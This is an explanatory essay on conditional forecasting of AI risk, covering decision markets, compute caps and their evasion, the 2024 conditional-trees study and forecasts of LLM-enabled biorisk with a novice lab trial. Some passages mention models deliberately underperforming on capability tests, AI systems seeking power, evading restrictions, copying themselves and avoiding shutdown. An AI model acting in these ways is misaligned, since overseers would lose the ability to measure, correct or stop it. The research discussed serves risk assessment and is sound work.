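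This answer works well when the important evidence is public, but AI developers keep much of theirs private, and governments may act on confidential tests. Outside traders would then have to treat a pause partly as evidence of what officials had seen. Letting officials and company staff trade would help only if they had enough money and legal freedom to move the price.

Decision markets can also reward dishonest forecasts. In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that, when the decision maker simply takes the action with the best forecast, a trader can profit by exaggerating the prospects of a worse action. Suppose the market correctly gives action A a 60% chance of success and wrongly gives action B 10%. A trader knows that B's true chance is 50%. The market pays for improvements in accuracy, so if B goes ahead, a trader who moves its forecast from 0.1 to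 *r* can expect to earn

(0.1 − 0.5)² − (*r* − 0.5)².

An honest trader moves B to 50%. The decision maker still chooses A, the market cancels the forecast for B, and the trader earns nothing. If the trader moves B to 61% instead, the decision maker chooses B, the worse action, and the trader expects to earn 0.16 − 0.012, or about 0.15.

Yiling Chen and colleagues described a solution in 2011. The decision maker gives every action some chance of being taken and divides the payment for each forecast by the probability of the action it concerned. If B has a 1% chance of going ahead, the market pays 100 times as much when it does. The expected payment for an honest forecast of B is then 0.01 × 100 × 0.16, or 0.16, while exaggerating earns only 0.15 on average, however that changes the chance of B. They proved that any scheme with this incentive must give every action some chance of being taken.

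Keeping forecasts honest this way is expensive. In the example, the honest forecast of B pays 56 units if B succeeds and costs the trader 24 if it fails, compared with 0.56 and 0.24 before the adjustment. Choosing B less often would raise these amounts further, and the organiser must be able to cover the payouts. The decision maker must also sometimes carry out an action that everyone believes is worse. The guarantee applies only to a trader who considers one forecast at a time, so a trader might still bluff early to profit from a later trade.

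Honest forecasts do not by themselves remove the bias in the pause example, because it comes from the question the forecasters were asked. Randomised decisions can help with both dishonest forecasts and this bias, provided the forecasters know what they are conditioning on.

### Asking for the effect

A planner can ask about the pause separately for each state of evidence the government might have when it decides. In the example, the risk would be 20% with the pause and 40% without it if danger is evident, and 2% with the pause and 4% without it if danger is not evident. The pause halves the risk in both cases. The planner can then combine the two comparisons using the 30% chance that danger is evident.

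Adding conditions to a forecasting question fully removes the bias only if they cover everything important that affects both the policy decision and the outcome. A question that mentioned public incidents but not secret test results would remove only part of the bias. Adding conditions can also hide the policy's effect. If the question fixed the time horizon that models will have a year after a compute cap begins, forecasters would hold constant what the cap is supposed to change, and the cap would seem to do little.

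Making the forecasts shortly before a scheduled vote can substitute for a long list of conditions, because forecasters then know most of what the legislators know. Hidden evidence therefore explains less of the difference between the forecast if the bill passes and the forecast if it fails. A close vote is especially useful. If a bill passes by one vote because a member was ill, its passage is little evidence about the danger, and the change in forecasts after the result mostly reflects the bill's expected effect.

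Planners can also compare start dates by asking about a cap that begins in January 2027 and the same cap beginning in July. Both questions assume that the government acts, which removes some of the difference between worried and unworried governments. An early start may still mean that danger appeared early, so the questions should give a reason for the date that is unrelated to danger, such as the legislative calendar.

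Randomisation gives the cleanest comparison, but the question has to mention it. Suppose a lottery replaces the government's judgement in 10% of cases and chooses a pause half the time. Forecasters would now answer 14% if asked only about a pause and 11% if asked only about no pause. The pause still looks harmful because most pauses still follow signs of danger. If the question specifies that the lottery made the choice, forecasters would answer 7.4% for a pause and 14.8% for no pause.

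A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to impose a national pause, but it could randomise smaller decisions, such as which companies auditors visit first or which eligible models undergo extra tests. Those experiments would show whether audits find hidden compute or tests find dangerous abilities. Someone would still have to estimate how much a national policy combining these measures would reduce the risk.

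The planner can also ask for the causal effect directly: "If a government imposed this pause for reasons unrelated to the danger, how much would the risk change?" Biosecurity experts have answered similar questions about safeguards. This wording avoids the wrong comparison, but the answer is hard to check because nobody can observe the same world with and without the pause. Running a policy through a model has the same drawback, since it removes selection bias but not model error.

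### Evasion and relocation

Companies and other governments will respond to a policy, so a forecast that holds everything else fixed may be unrealistic even when the policy's adoption gives no information about other conditions. Some responses would weaken a compute cap. AI Futures Project warns that a company could pay an outside firm to generate training data, or train on records of its customers' conversations. If the rules depended on capability tests, a company might deliberately make its models underperform. A company that expected a complete halt to training could generate data in advance and use it when training resumed.

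The full version of Dean and Larsen's proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), also covers misreporting. Companies might count capabilities research as something else or use compute outside the disclosures. Dean and Larsen believe that their basic auditing method would not withstand such attempts, but that stronger measures could limit the error to about 6%.

If that 6% were a share of all the company's compute, and all of it went to hidden capabilities research, a 15% cap would in effect be a 21% cap. The cut would shrink from 4.4-fold to 3.1-fold, and the longest possible delay would fall from about 15 months to just under a year. Good auditing would preserve most of the effect, but with an error of 20%, the longest possible delay would be about six months.

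If a policy limits only training, companies can keep improving their algorithms. The unused improvements build up into what Lifland calls a software overhang, which may produce a burst of progress once training is allowed. Other countries could also steal the improvements in the meantime. International agreements have a similar weakness if one party breaks them. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Forethought argues that even detecting a violation within a few days might be too slow, because an intelligence explosion could be over by then.

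Some responses are legal and harder to classify as evasion. A cap would push compute towards customers, which might lower prices and bring in more revenue. The company could spend that revenue on more chips, and 15% of the larger total would give it more compute for research. Lower prices for existing models would also help anyone who wanted to misuse them. Tadepalli, however, thinks research compute's role in Anthropic's acceleration is a reason to favour rules restricting such compute. A cap would limit how much compute a company could add as its researchers became more productive, while a waiting period would not.

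A national policy also leaves foreign developers free to continue. AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted. Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms, so a US slowdown would slow them too. Parrack is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. That advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and the United States could not.

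On these estimates, a 15% cap that held US companies back by a year might delay the first American model to cross a threshold by a year, but the first model anywhere by only several months. A forecast conditioned on a US law should therefore specify which developers the outcome covers, and a planner worried about attacks from any source needs the forecast for all of them.

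## How do conditional forecast trees work, and what have they found?

Planners can't get a forecast for every possible law, budget and incident, so someone has to choose which conditions to ask about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues, points out that tracking short-run events helps only if they are precursors of the disaster. It argues that forecasting tournaments should reward people for finding such events. Conditional trees are one way to look for them.

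### How the 2024 study built its tree

McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, tested the method at the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make forecasts more useful. Their final outcome was human extinction caused by AI by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, provided AI was a proximate cause. The work had five steps:

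1. **Interviews.** The researchers spent about an hour with each of 21 experts and 3 superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it a lot. An event had to be at least 10% likely, sometimes on the assumption that an earlier event in the tree had already happened. Most people named about three, typically for 2030, 2050 and 2070, and gave a new probability of extinction for each.
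2. **Question writing.** Staff turned the events into 75 forecasting questions with rules for deciding the answer, though the published list marks more than a dozen as unfinished.
3. **Screening.** Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Staff who knew the experts' views made similar quick judgements on their behalf.
4. **Forecasting.** The same superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question that passed. They estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Eleven experts each answered a few of the questions.
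5. **Comparison.** The superforecasters did the same for some of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market.

The superforecasters rated 13 tree questions and 10 platform questions. On average, they gave extinction a 0.25% chance, compared with 16.8% for the experts.

### Value of information

The researchers ranked the questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to one question to change their forecast of another. Let U be the final outcome and c the event. A forecaster who has given P(U), P(c) and P(U | c) has also fixed the forecast for the case where the event fails to happen:

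P(U | not c) = (P(U) − P(c) · P(U | c)) / (1 − P(c)).

The next step is to measure how far each possible new forecast lies from the old one. McCaslin and colleagues used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a yes-or-no outcome whose probability moves from *p* to *q*, it is

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* · log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) · log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

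It is zero if the forecast stays the same and grows as *q* moves away from *p*. VOI is the average of the two divergences, weighted by how likely each answer is:

VOI = P(c) · D(P(U | c), P(U)) + (1 − P(c)) · D(P(U | not c), P(U)).

The most informative question is whether U itself will happen. Its VOI is the forecaster's entire uncertainty about U, or −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*). Dividing a question's VOI by this maximum gives the share of that uncertainty the forecaster expects the answer to remove. The division also makes results comparable between forecasters, because someone who starts out nearly certain has little uncertainty to remove.

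Suppose a forecaster gives U a 10% chance and the event a 30% chance, and would raise the forecast of U to 20% if the event happened. If it doesn't happen, the forecast has to fall to 0.04/0.7, or about 5.7%. With natural logarithms, the divergences are 0.0444 for a yes and 0.0119 for a no, so

VOI = 0.3 × 0.0444 + 0.7 × 0.0119 ≈ 0.0216.

The maximum is 0.325, so the question scores about 6.7%. Even though the event would double the risk, learning whether it happens would remove less than a tenth of the uncertainty on average. If the event had only a 1% chance but still doubled the risk, the score would fall to 0.14%, because the forecaster would almost certainly learn very little.

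### Results

The table gives the scores for some of the events. The multiplier is P(U | c) divided by P(U), averaged over the superforecasters.

| Event | Superforecasters' chance of the event | Multiplier | Superforecasters' score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world responds poorly (by 2050) | 6% | 23.2 | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 16% | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
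| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (to 2030) | 33% | 2.5 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power (by 2050) | 38% | 2.4 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts judge that someone could cheaply make an extinction-level pathogen within decades (by 2030) | 39% | 1.9 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Spending on compute is high, experts find AI hard to align with human aims, and politicians pay little attention (by 2070) | 38% | 1.3 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
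| No AI system is both highly capable and convincingly aligned (by 2070) | 34% | 0.8 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| A US government limits how much compute someone can have (by 2050) | Not given | Not given | 0.13% | Not asked |

Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than all 10 platform questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = .025). Among those resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

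The ninefold difference is between small scores, since the average tree question for 2030 scored only about 1.2%. The tree questions also had an advantage, because most of them reached the final survey by scoring well in the screening, while the platform questions were included because they were popular. Platforms don't usually choose questions for what they reveal about something else.

One superforecaster accounts for much of the result in the second row. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%, if it happened. By the formula above, that answer scores 25%, while the other seven scored about 0.5% on average, with an average multiplier of about 1. Without this answer, the tree questions' advantage for 2030 would shrink from ninefold to about sixfold. The top score of 6.34% also depends heavily on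 one strong opinion. McCaslin and colleagues kept such answers because an outlier in a group of eight may represent a real minority in a larger population. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, no tree question's score differed significantly from any other's.

The superforecasters' scores were also unstable. For the 2030 questions, the correlation between a person's scores in the one-minute round and in the 20-minute round two months later was 0.03, or almost no relationship. In the quick round, every superforecaster gave deep-learning revenue a score of zero, but it later ranked second for 2030. The quick answers didn't count toward the final scores, but they helped decide which questions got one, so the screening may have removed better questions than it kept. The researchers picked a question about AI systems buying goods on their own at random from the bottom half, and the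 experts ranked it second for 2030.

Some forecasters gave probabilities that contradicted each other. For example, suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens. The chance of both is then 2%, so their overall chance of extinction can't be 1%. The survey software caught such answers and asked people to revise them, and the researchers followed up on any that remained. The mistake would be easier for forecasters to see if the survey also asked for the chance of extinction without the event, and checked that the weighted average of the two conditional forecasts matched the overall one.

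### What a link in the tree means

An event in a conditional tree can change a forecast because of what it reveals, even if it doesn't cause the outcome, as with the pause in the previous section. The superforecasters lowered their risk estimate if no AI that is both capable and aligned exists by 2070, probably because they took this to mean that no highly capable AI exists. The experts raised theirs, and this question was the most informative one for them.

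Events that reveal danger can also provoke a response. After the study came out, a reader asked why experts thought extinction was much more likely if AI systems had shut people out of voting or banking, since such a scandal might make governments act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that this kind of incident might not provoke a strong response or might be hard to recover from. In a related project, concerned experts said they would lower their estimates after a series of incidents that killed many people or caused great damage, mostly because they expected society to react.

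The multipliers therefore don't measure the effect of preventing an event, since stopping one AI system from freezing bank accounts could remove the warning sign without reducing the danger.

### Compute and investment as conditions

A legal limit on compute scored 0.13%, about a fiftieth of the score for mass deaths, so at first sight compute seems hardly worth conditioning on. Investment is less clear, because revenue growth scored higher than a power-seeking AI system did, at least among the superforecasters.

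The compute question was a weak test, though. It came from Metaculus, not from the interviews, and even a city ordinance limiting one company's hardware would count as a yes. As with the pause, a limit could also be a sign of danger, which would partly cancel its benefit in the forecast. The interviewed experts proposed more direct questions. One was whether the largest training run by 2030 would use at least 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP while algorithms improved about as fast as Cotra's biological-anchors model assumed. Another was whether the performance of AI chips would slow to doubling only every five years. Neither question reached the 20-minute round, so the study didn't carefully measure how informative training compute is.

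The choice of final outcome matters even more. Suppose a chip shortage delays a biological threshold from 2028 to 2032. That would greatly change a forecast for 2028 but barely affect one for 2100, by which time nearly everyone in these studies expects very capable AI. A forecaster can therefore give compute a tiny score for extinction this century and a large one for the date of a threshold. For instance, the tenfold training run in the earlier biological example, which used invented numbers, scores 4.8% for a crossing by the end of 2028.

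Compute may also be more informative in combination with other conditions. One question combined high spending on compute, hard alignment and political neglect. The experts gave a 10.19% chance that the answer would be yes, and on average would multiply their risk estimate by 4.2 if it were. Spending mostly sets the date in that question, since a panel judges how hard alignment looks once the world has spent a trillion dollars on compute for AI. The experts seem to have cared less about the spending itself than about whether anyone had solved alignment by then.

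One weakness of observed harm as a condition is that it comes late. VOI measures how much a forecast would change but not how much time would be left to act on it. Forecasters would learn a great deal from an accident that killed a million people, but a planner would have wanted to know earlier. A planner might reasonably prefer a less informative question that can be answered sooner, such as one about growth in compute, which is often visible well before the models it makes possible.

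### How events combine

Each path through a tree is one combination of events happening or not happening, and each path needs its own forecast of the final outcome. To find a path's probability, the forecaster multiplies the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on. Four yes-or-no events make 16 paths and ten make 1,024, so trees have to stay small.

It is tempting to skip this work and multiply the separate updates. If one event doubles the risk and another doubles it too, perhaps both together quadruple it. Bayes' rule shows when this is right:

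P(U | A and B) / P(U) = P(A and B | U) / P(A and B).

The right-hand side splits into the two separate multipliers if A and B are independent, both overall and in the futures where U happens. Warning signs about AI are rarely independent, because several will tend to appear together if AI systems are dangerous. The second sign therefore adds less than it would have alone.

Take two events that each match the worked example, with a 30% chance of happening and a risk of 20% if they do. Suppose they often occur together:

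| What happens | Probability | Risk of U |
|---|---|---|
| Both events | 20% | 25% |
| Exactly one event | 20% | 10% |
| Neither event | 60% | 5% |

These figures average to the original 10%, and each event alone still doubles the risk, but both together multiply it by only 2.5. Someone who multiplied the updates would forecast 40% instead of 25%. Adding the questions' scores also overstates how much they reduce uncertainty together. Each question alone removes 6.7% of the uncertainty, but both together remove 8.8%, less than the 13.3% you would get by adding their scores. A planner who picks the five highest-scoring questions from a list may therefore learn little more than from the first two.

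McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about combinations of four of the top events: mass deaths, people shut out of ordinary life, power-seeking and feasible pathogens. The forecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations and the risk of extinction if it occurred. The group's average risk would be 10.7 times its starting level if all four events happened, and 0.3 times that level if none did. The multipliers for the separate events were 23.2, 13.4, 2.4 and 1.9. These can't simply be multiplied together, because their product is about 1,400, which would raise the group's starting risk of 0.94% in this survey to an impossible probability of about 1,300%.

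Dependence between the events explains only part of this difference. Each separate multiplier is an average of individual people's ratios, so one person who goes from 0.1% to 10% can dominate the average. The 10.7 is the group's average risk after divided by its average risk before, which gives more weight to people who started with higher estimates. That is why all four disasters together appear to raise the risk less than mass deaths alone. The starting risk also rose, from 0.25% in the main survey to 0.94% in this one, mostly because one superforecaster went from 1% to 4.2%.

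Sometimes two events together matter more than multiplying their separate effects would suggest. A cheap method for making a deadly pathogen may change little until AI systems will help people use it. The researchers suspect that most of the best questions combine events in this way, because adding a second, independent piece of information usually makes a good question slightly better. But the combined question is harder to forecast, and if it requires both events, the answer is less likely to be yes.

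### Events that would change people's minds

A question can be informative for two people without reducing their disagreement. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues looked for questions that would reduce it. They brought together 11 AI risk sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the project involved eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls in spring 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

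The sceptics' median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the discussion. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle to agreement.

Participants then looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers would most change their forecasts, usually about events by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments but would become more worried if these abilities were demonstrated. The concerned group would be reassured if years of progress passed without them. But the participants' forecasts implied that the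 answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

A small figure is not very surprising, because a forecaster's possible future forecasts must average to the present one. Neither side can therefore expect to be persuaded by the other. If one coming event were likely to settle the argument, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

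Most of the other cruxes mattered to only one side. Concerned participants cared most about progress in aligning AI, while sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI ability were weak cruxes for both sides. This fits the low scores for several ability questions in the tree study, but the two projects are not independent evidence, because all eight superforecasters who rated the tree questions had taken part in the collaboration and the tree study drew its expert raters from the same pool.

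The two sides disagreed much more about what advanced AI would do than about whether it would be built. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. Conditioning the forecasts on compute or investment up to 2030 would do little to settle that 400-year disagreement. Nobody knows how much several cruxes together would narrow the gap, because participants were not asked how their answers were related.

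### Later uses and the early nodes

Conditional trees have had some use since the study. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened to the public in August 2024 with the extinction question, four of the most informative events and a conditional pair linking each event to extinction. Manifold hosts similar questions. A larger crowd can reduce the influence of one unusual answer, but these pairs treat each event separately, so they don't show how the events combine. The institute has also tried trees on baseball games, where the outcome is known in hours instead of decades.

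The revenue question resolves yes if revenue from deep learning doubles over every two-year period from 2023 to 2030. The superforecasters gave this a 33% chance and the experts 17%. The evidence so far favours a yes, since Todd's figures show the revenue of frontier AI companies more than tripling every year since 2024. The answer could still be no, because the question covers the whole industry, relies on market researchers' estimates and would fail if revenue didn't double in even one of the two-year periods. If the answer is yes, the superforecasters' multiplier implies that they should think extinction is more likely.

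They may have underestimated other kinds of progress too. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, superforecasters in one of the institute's earlier tournaments gave an average chance of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while experts gave 24.6%. Such errors also distort VOI, because the formula weights each update by the chance of the event.

A strict government policy might not settle the compute question, which is about limits on the amount of compute available. A rule like the 15% cap on capabilities research restricts how a company uses its compute, so it might not count. By contrast, a yes on the power-seeking question requires only that developers try to disable a system that cost at least $5 million after it does something such as hacking or working around its restrictions. Forecasters who had imagined a more dramatic incident might then change their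 minds less than they predicted. McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions resolve to check this.

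## What happened when a forecast's condition came true?

Most of the conditions in the tree study will not resolve until 2030 or later, but the condition of one forecast about biological risk has already come true. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a human-caused epidemic would be if large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, reached certain levels of ability. Within months of the survey, it turned out that a model had reached one of them.

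### The forecast

Williams and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to forecast the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. They gave an unconditional forecast and then forecasts for 13 scenarios, each of which assumed that LLMs had achieved a particular result in early 2026. In one scenario, an LLM matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to solve problems in virology experiments.

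Respondents also estimated how much two kinds of safeguard would help if AI had enabled some share of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. The first would require developers of frontier models to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders.

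| What respondents assumed | Median expert's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (unconditional forecast) | 0.3% |
| An LLM matches the top team of virologists on the test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. Several other capabilities raised the experts' median by about as much as the virology test did.

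The experts expected the safeguards to remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or nearly 90%. AI capability is the same in both rows, so respondents had no reason to treat the safeguards as a sign of danger, the way they might treat a pause.

Oddly, the experts' median forecast was higher if a model passed a written test than if AI had actually enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests that many experts treated passing the test as nearly equivalent to the hazard.

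### A condition met five years early

The median respondent did not expect any LLM to match the top virologists until after 2030. Williams and colleagues then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to test this and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025. A second condition, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats, had probably been met too.

The respondents were therefore wrong about the date by at least five years, but their conditional forecasts remained usable because they did not depend on the date. Someone who gives a 0.3% chance overall and a 1.5% chance if the condition holds can't have given the condition more than a 20% chance, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once the condition is true, that person can replace the 0.3% with the 1.5%. A planner with only unconditional forecasts would have known that the 0.3% was out of date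 but not what to replace it with.

The mistake about the date still mattered, because a planner who expected to need safeguards in 2030 would have started building them far too late.

A usable forecast can still be wrong. Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate before the end of 2028, and even then one year will provide little evidence, because a year without an epidemic is very likely whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%.

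The 1.5% may also have been too high. When a model passes a test five years early, either AI has improved faster than people expected or the test was easier than it looked. Respondents who thought the test was far out of reach may have assumed that any model able to pass it would also be very good at everything else an attacker needs. But passing the test was the only condition, and o3 may not have had those other abilities when it met it.

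### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested one of those abilities directly. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and LLMs. The LLM group could use several leading models without their safety filters, including o3, the model that had matched the virologists.

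Of the 77 people with LLMs, 4 (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) of the 76 people with only the internet. The difference could easily be due to chance.

LLMs did seem to help a little with individual tasks. The group with LLMs did better on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

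So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If LLMs had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A very large effect is less plausible, because a rough 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, has an upper end of about 7 percentage points in favour of LLMs.

That upper limit is useful because Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, had already proposed a hazard threshold defined by a trial result. The threshold is mainly that AI enables an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, but also that AI helps design attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. The novices in the trial did separate and partly simplified tasks, so their results can't settle whether AI had crossed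 the threshold. But even on those tasks, the improvement was probably less than 10 percentage points.

### What forecasters expected, and how they changed their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for the share of people who would complete the core tasks.

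| | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' medians were closest to the result and the virologists' were furthest from it, with the biosecurity experts' in between, though the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant. The virologists were furthest out mainly because they overestimated how well novices would do without AI. The virologists' medians imply that LLMs would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' imply that it would double. The researchers who designed the trial were also too optimistic, having planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%.

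The same respondents forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Their median was 0.3%, which is surprising because o3 had passed the virology test months earlier, and the experts in the first study had said they would give 1.5% in that case. The second group's forecast was no higher than the first group's had been before anyone knew the condition was true.

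The comparison is loose because the two groups contained different people, and some of the second group may not have heard of the test result. The second question also counted costly outbreaks with fewer deaths, although that should have made the estimated risk higher. Still, the comparison suggests that when a condition comes true, people may not raise their forecasts as much as the conditional forecast implied.

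Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, knowing the trial's results and one another's predictions. Their median risk estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial's results most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

The forecasts also moved closer together. Parry and colleagues see this as growing consensus, but some of the convergence may have come from respondents adjusting towards the group, which would have happened whatever the trial found.

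A fall of a third is modest for a result that surprised most respondents. This may be partly because the question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and such accidents don't depend on novices using chatbots. Respondents also lowered their estimates of what novices could do much more than their estimates of the outbreak risk, which suggests that they saw novices' skill as only one of several factors in that risk.

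Their answers about future trials are consistent with this. If a repeat with newer models found that 25% of people succeeded with LLMs and 5% without, their median estimate of the risk would roughly double, to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. The experts in the first study gave a similar figure, 1.25%, when they assumed AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The two groups thus gave similar forecasts when the condition described what people could do, though they answered different questions and both could be wrong.

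### Why a model can pass the test without creating the hazard

The virology test and the trial measure different points on the path to an epidemic. Let B mean that a model passes the test, H that it greatly increases what novices can do in a laboratory, and U that an epidemic follows. Then

P(U | B) = P(U | B and H) · P(H | B) + P(U | B and not H) · P(not H | B).

Suppose the risk is 1.3% if AI greatly helps novices and 0.2% if it doesn't. A forecaster who thinks a model that can pass the test has an 80% chance of greatly helping novices should put the risk at about 1.1%. One who thinks the chance is 10% should put it at about 0.3%. The two agree completely about how dangerous skilled novices would be but disagree about what the test measures. This disagreement is a source of error in the forecasting model, and once an AI has passed the test, more information about compute or dates can't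 remove it.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why P(H | B) may be low. Experts write the test questions in technical language and include the relevant details, but a novice may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Some practical skills are also easier to learn by watching someone, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Many participants also didn't use the models fully, and 40% of those with LLMs never uploaded an image.

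Novices do much better when the whole task takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as novices without them, and they beat experts on several tests. But they often did worse than the models alone, because they didn't know how to draw out the models' full ability.

Models can also have the relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions about which experiment to run next. The best agents met about 41% of the criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. LabBench is one company's small benchmark, but OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) similarly warns that benchmarks made from the polished charts and images in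 scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work.

People disagree about how much a lack of practical experience protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that novices can learn basic laboratory skills in weeks and that only expert judgement takes years. The trial provides some evidence against this, since success rates were low in both groups and more than 90% of participants did not complete the core tasks in eight weeks.

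Yet poor practical skills don't fully explain the failures. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given wrong advice, including on work that needed no laboratory skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If wrong advice was a large part of the problem, P(H | B) is higher for today's models than it was for o3, even though both pass the same test.

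A laboratory trial also leaves out much of the hazard. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody in the trial intended to hurt anyone. Righetti's model tries to account for what the trial omits by multiplying the number of people able to make a virus by the chance that they would try, escape detection and start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that crossing the proposed threshold increases the number of people able to make a virus about elevenfold, but increases the annual risk of such an attack by a lone person or tiny group only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. The risk rises less because most of the people who gain the ability belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack.

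Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave lower median estimates, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Righetti's 90% range for the risk after the threshold runs from 0.15% to 13%, which is too wide to convert a trial result into a precise risk.

### Testing newer models

A condition based on a trial is closer to the hazard than one based on a benchmark, but it takes longer to resolve. Developers can run a benchmark within days. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new frontier models while it was under way. Righetti, who worked on both the trial and the first forecasting study, proposes in a post for METR (2026) that researchers run such trials about twice a year and use them to check what benchmark scores mean. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which Righetti considers comparable to a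 leading biology benchmark.

Respondents in the second survey expected slow progress. Their median prediction was that 7% of people with LLMs would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described a trial with more advanced models as yet to happen, so the prediction remains untested. Planners shouldn't rely heavily on the prediction, because the same kind of forecaster was at least five years too pessimistic about the virology test.

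Developers have had to decide without such a trial. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. That puts the model over the company's first threshold, CB-1. Anthropic also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the second threshold, CB-2, which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

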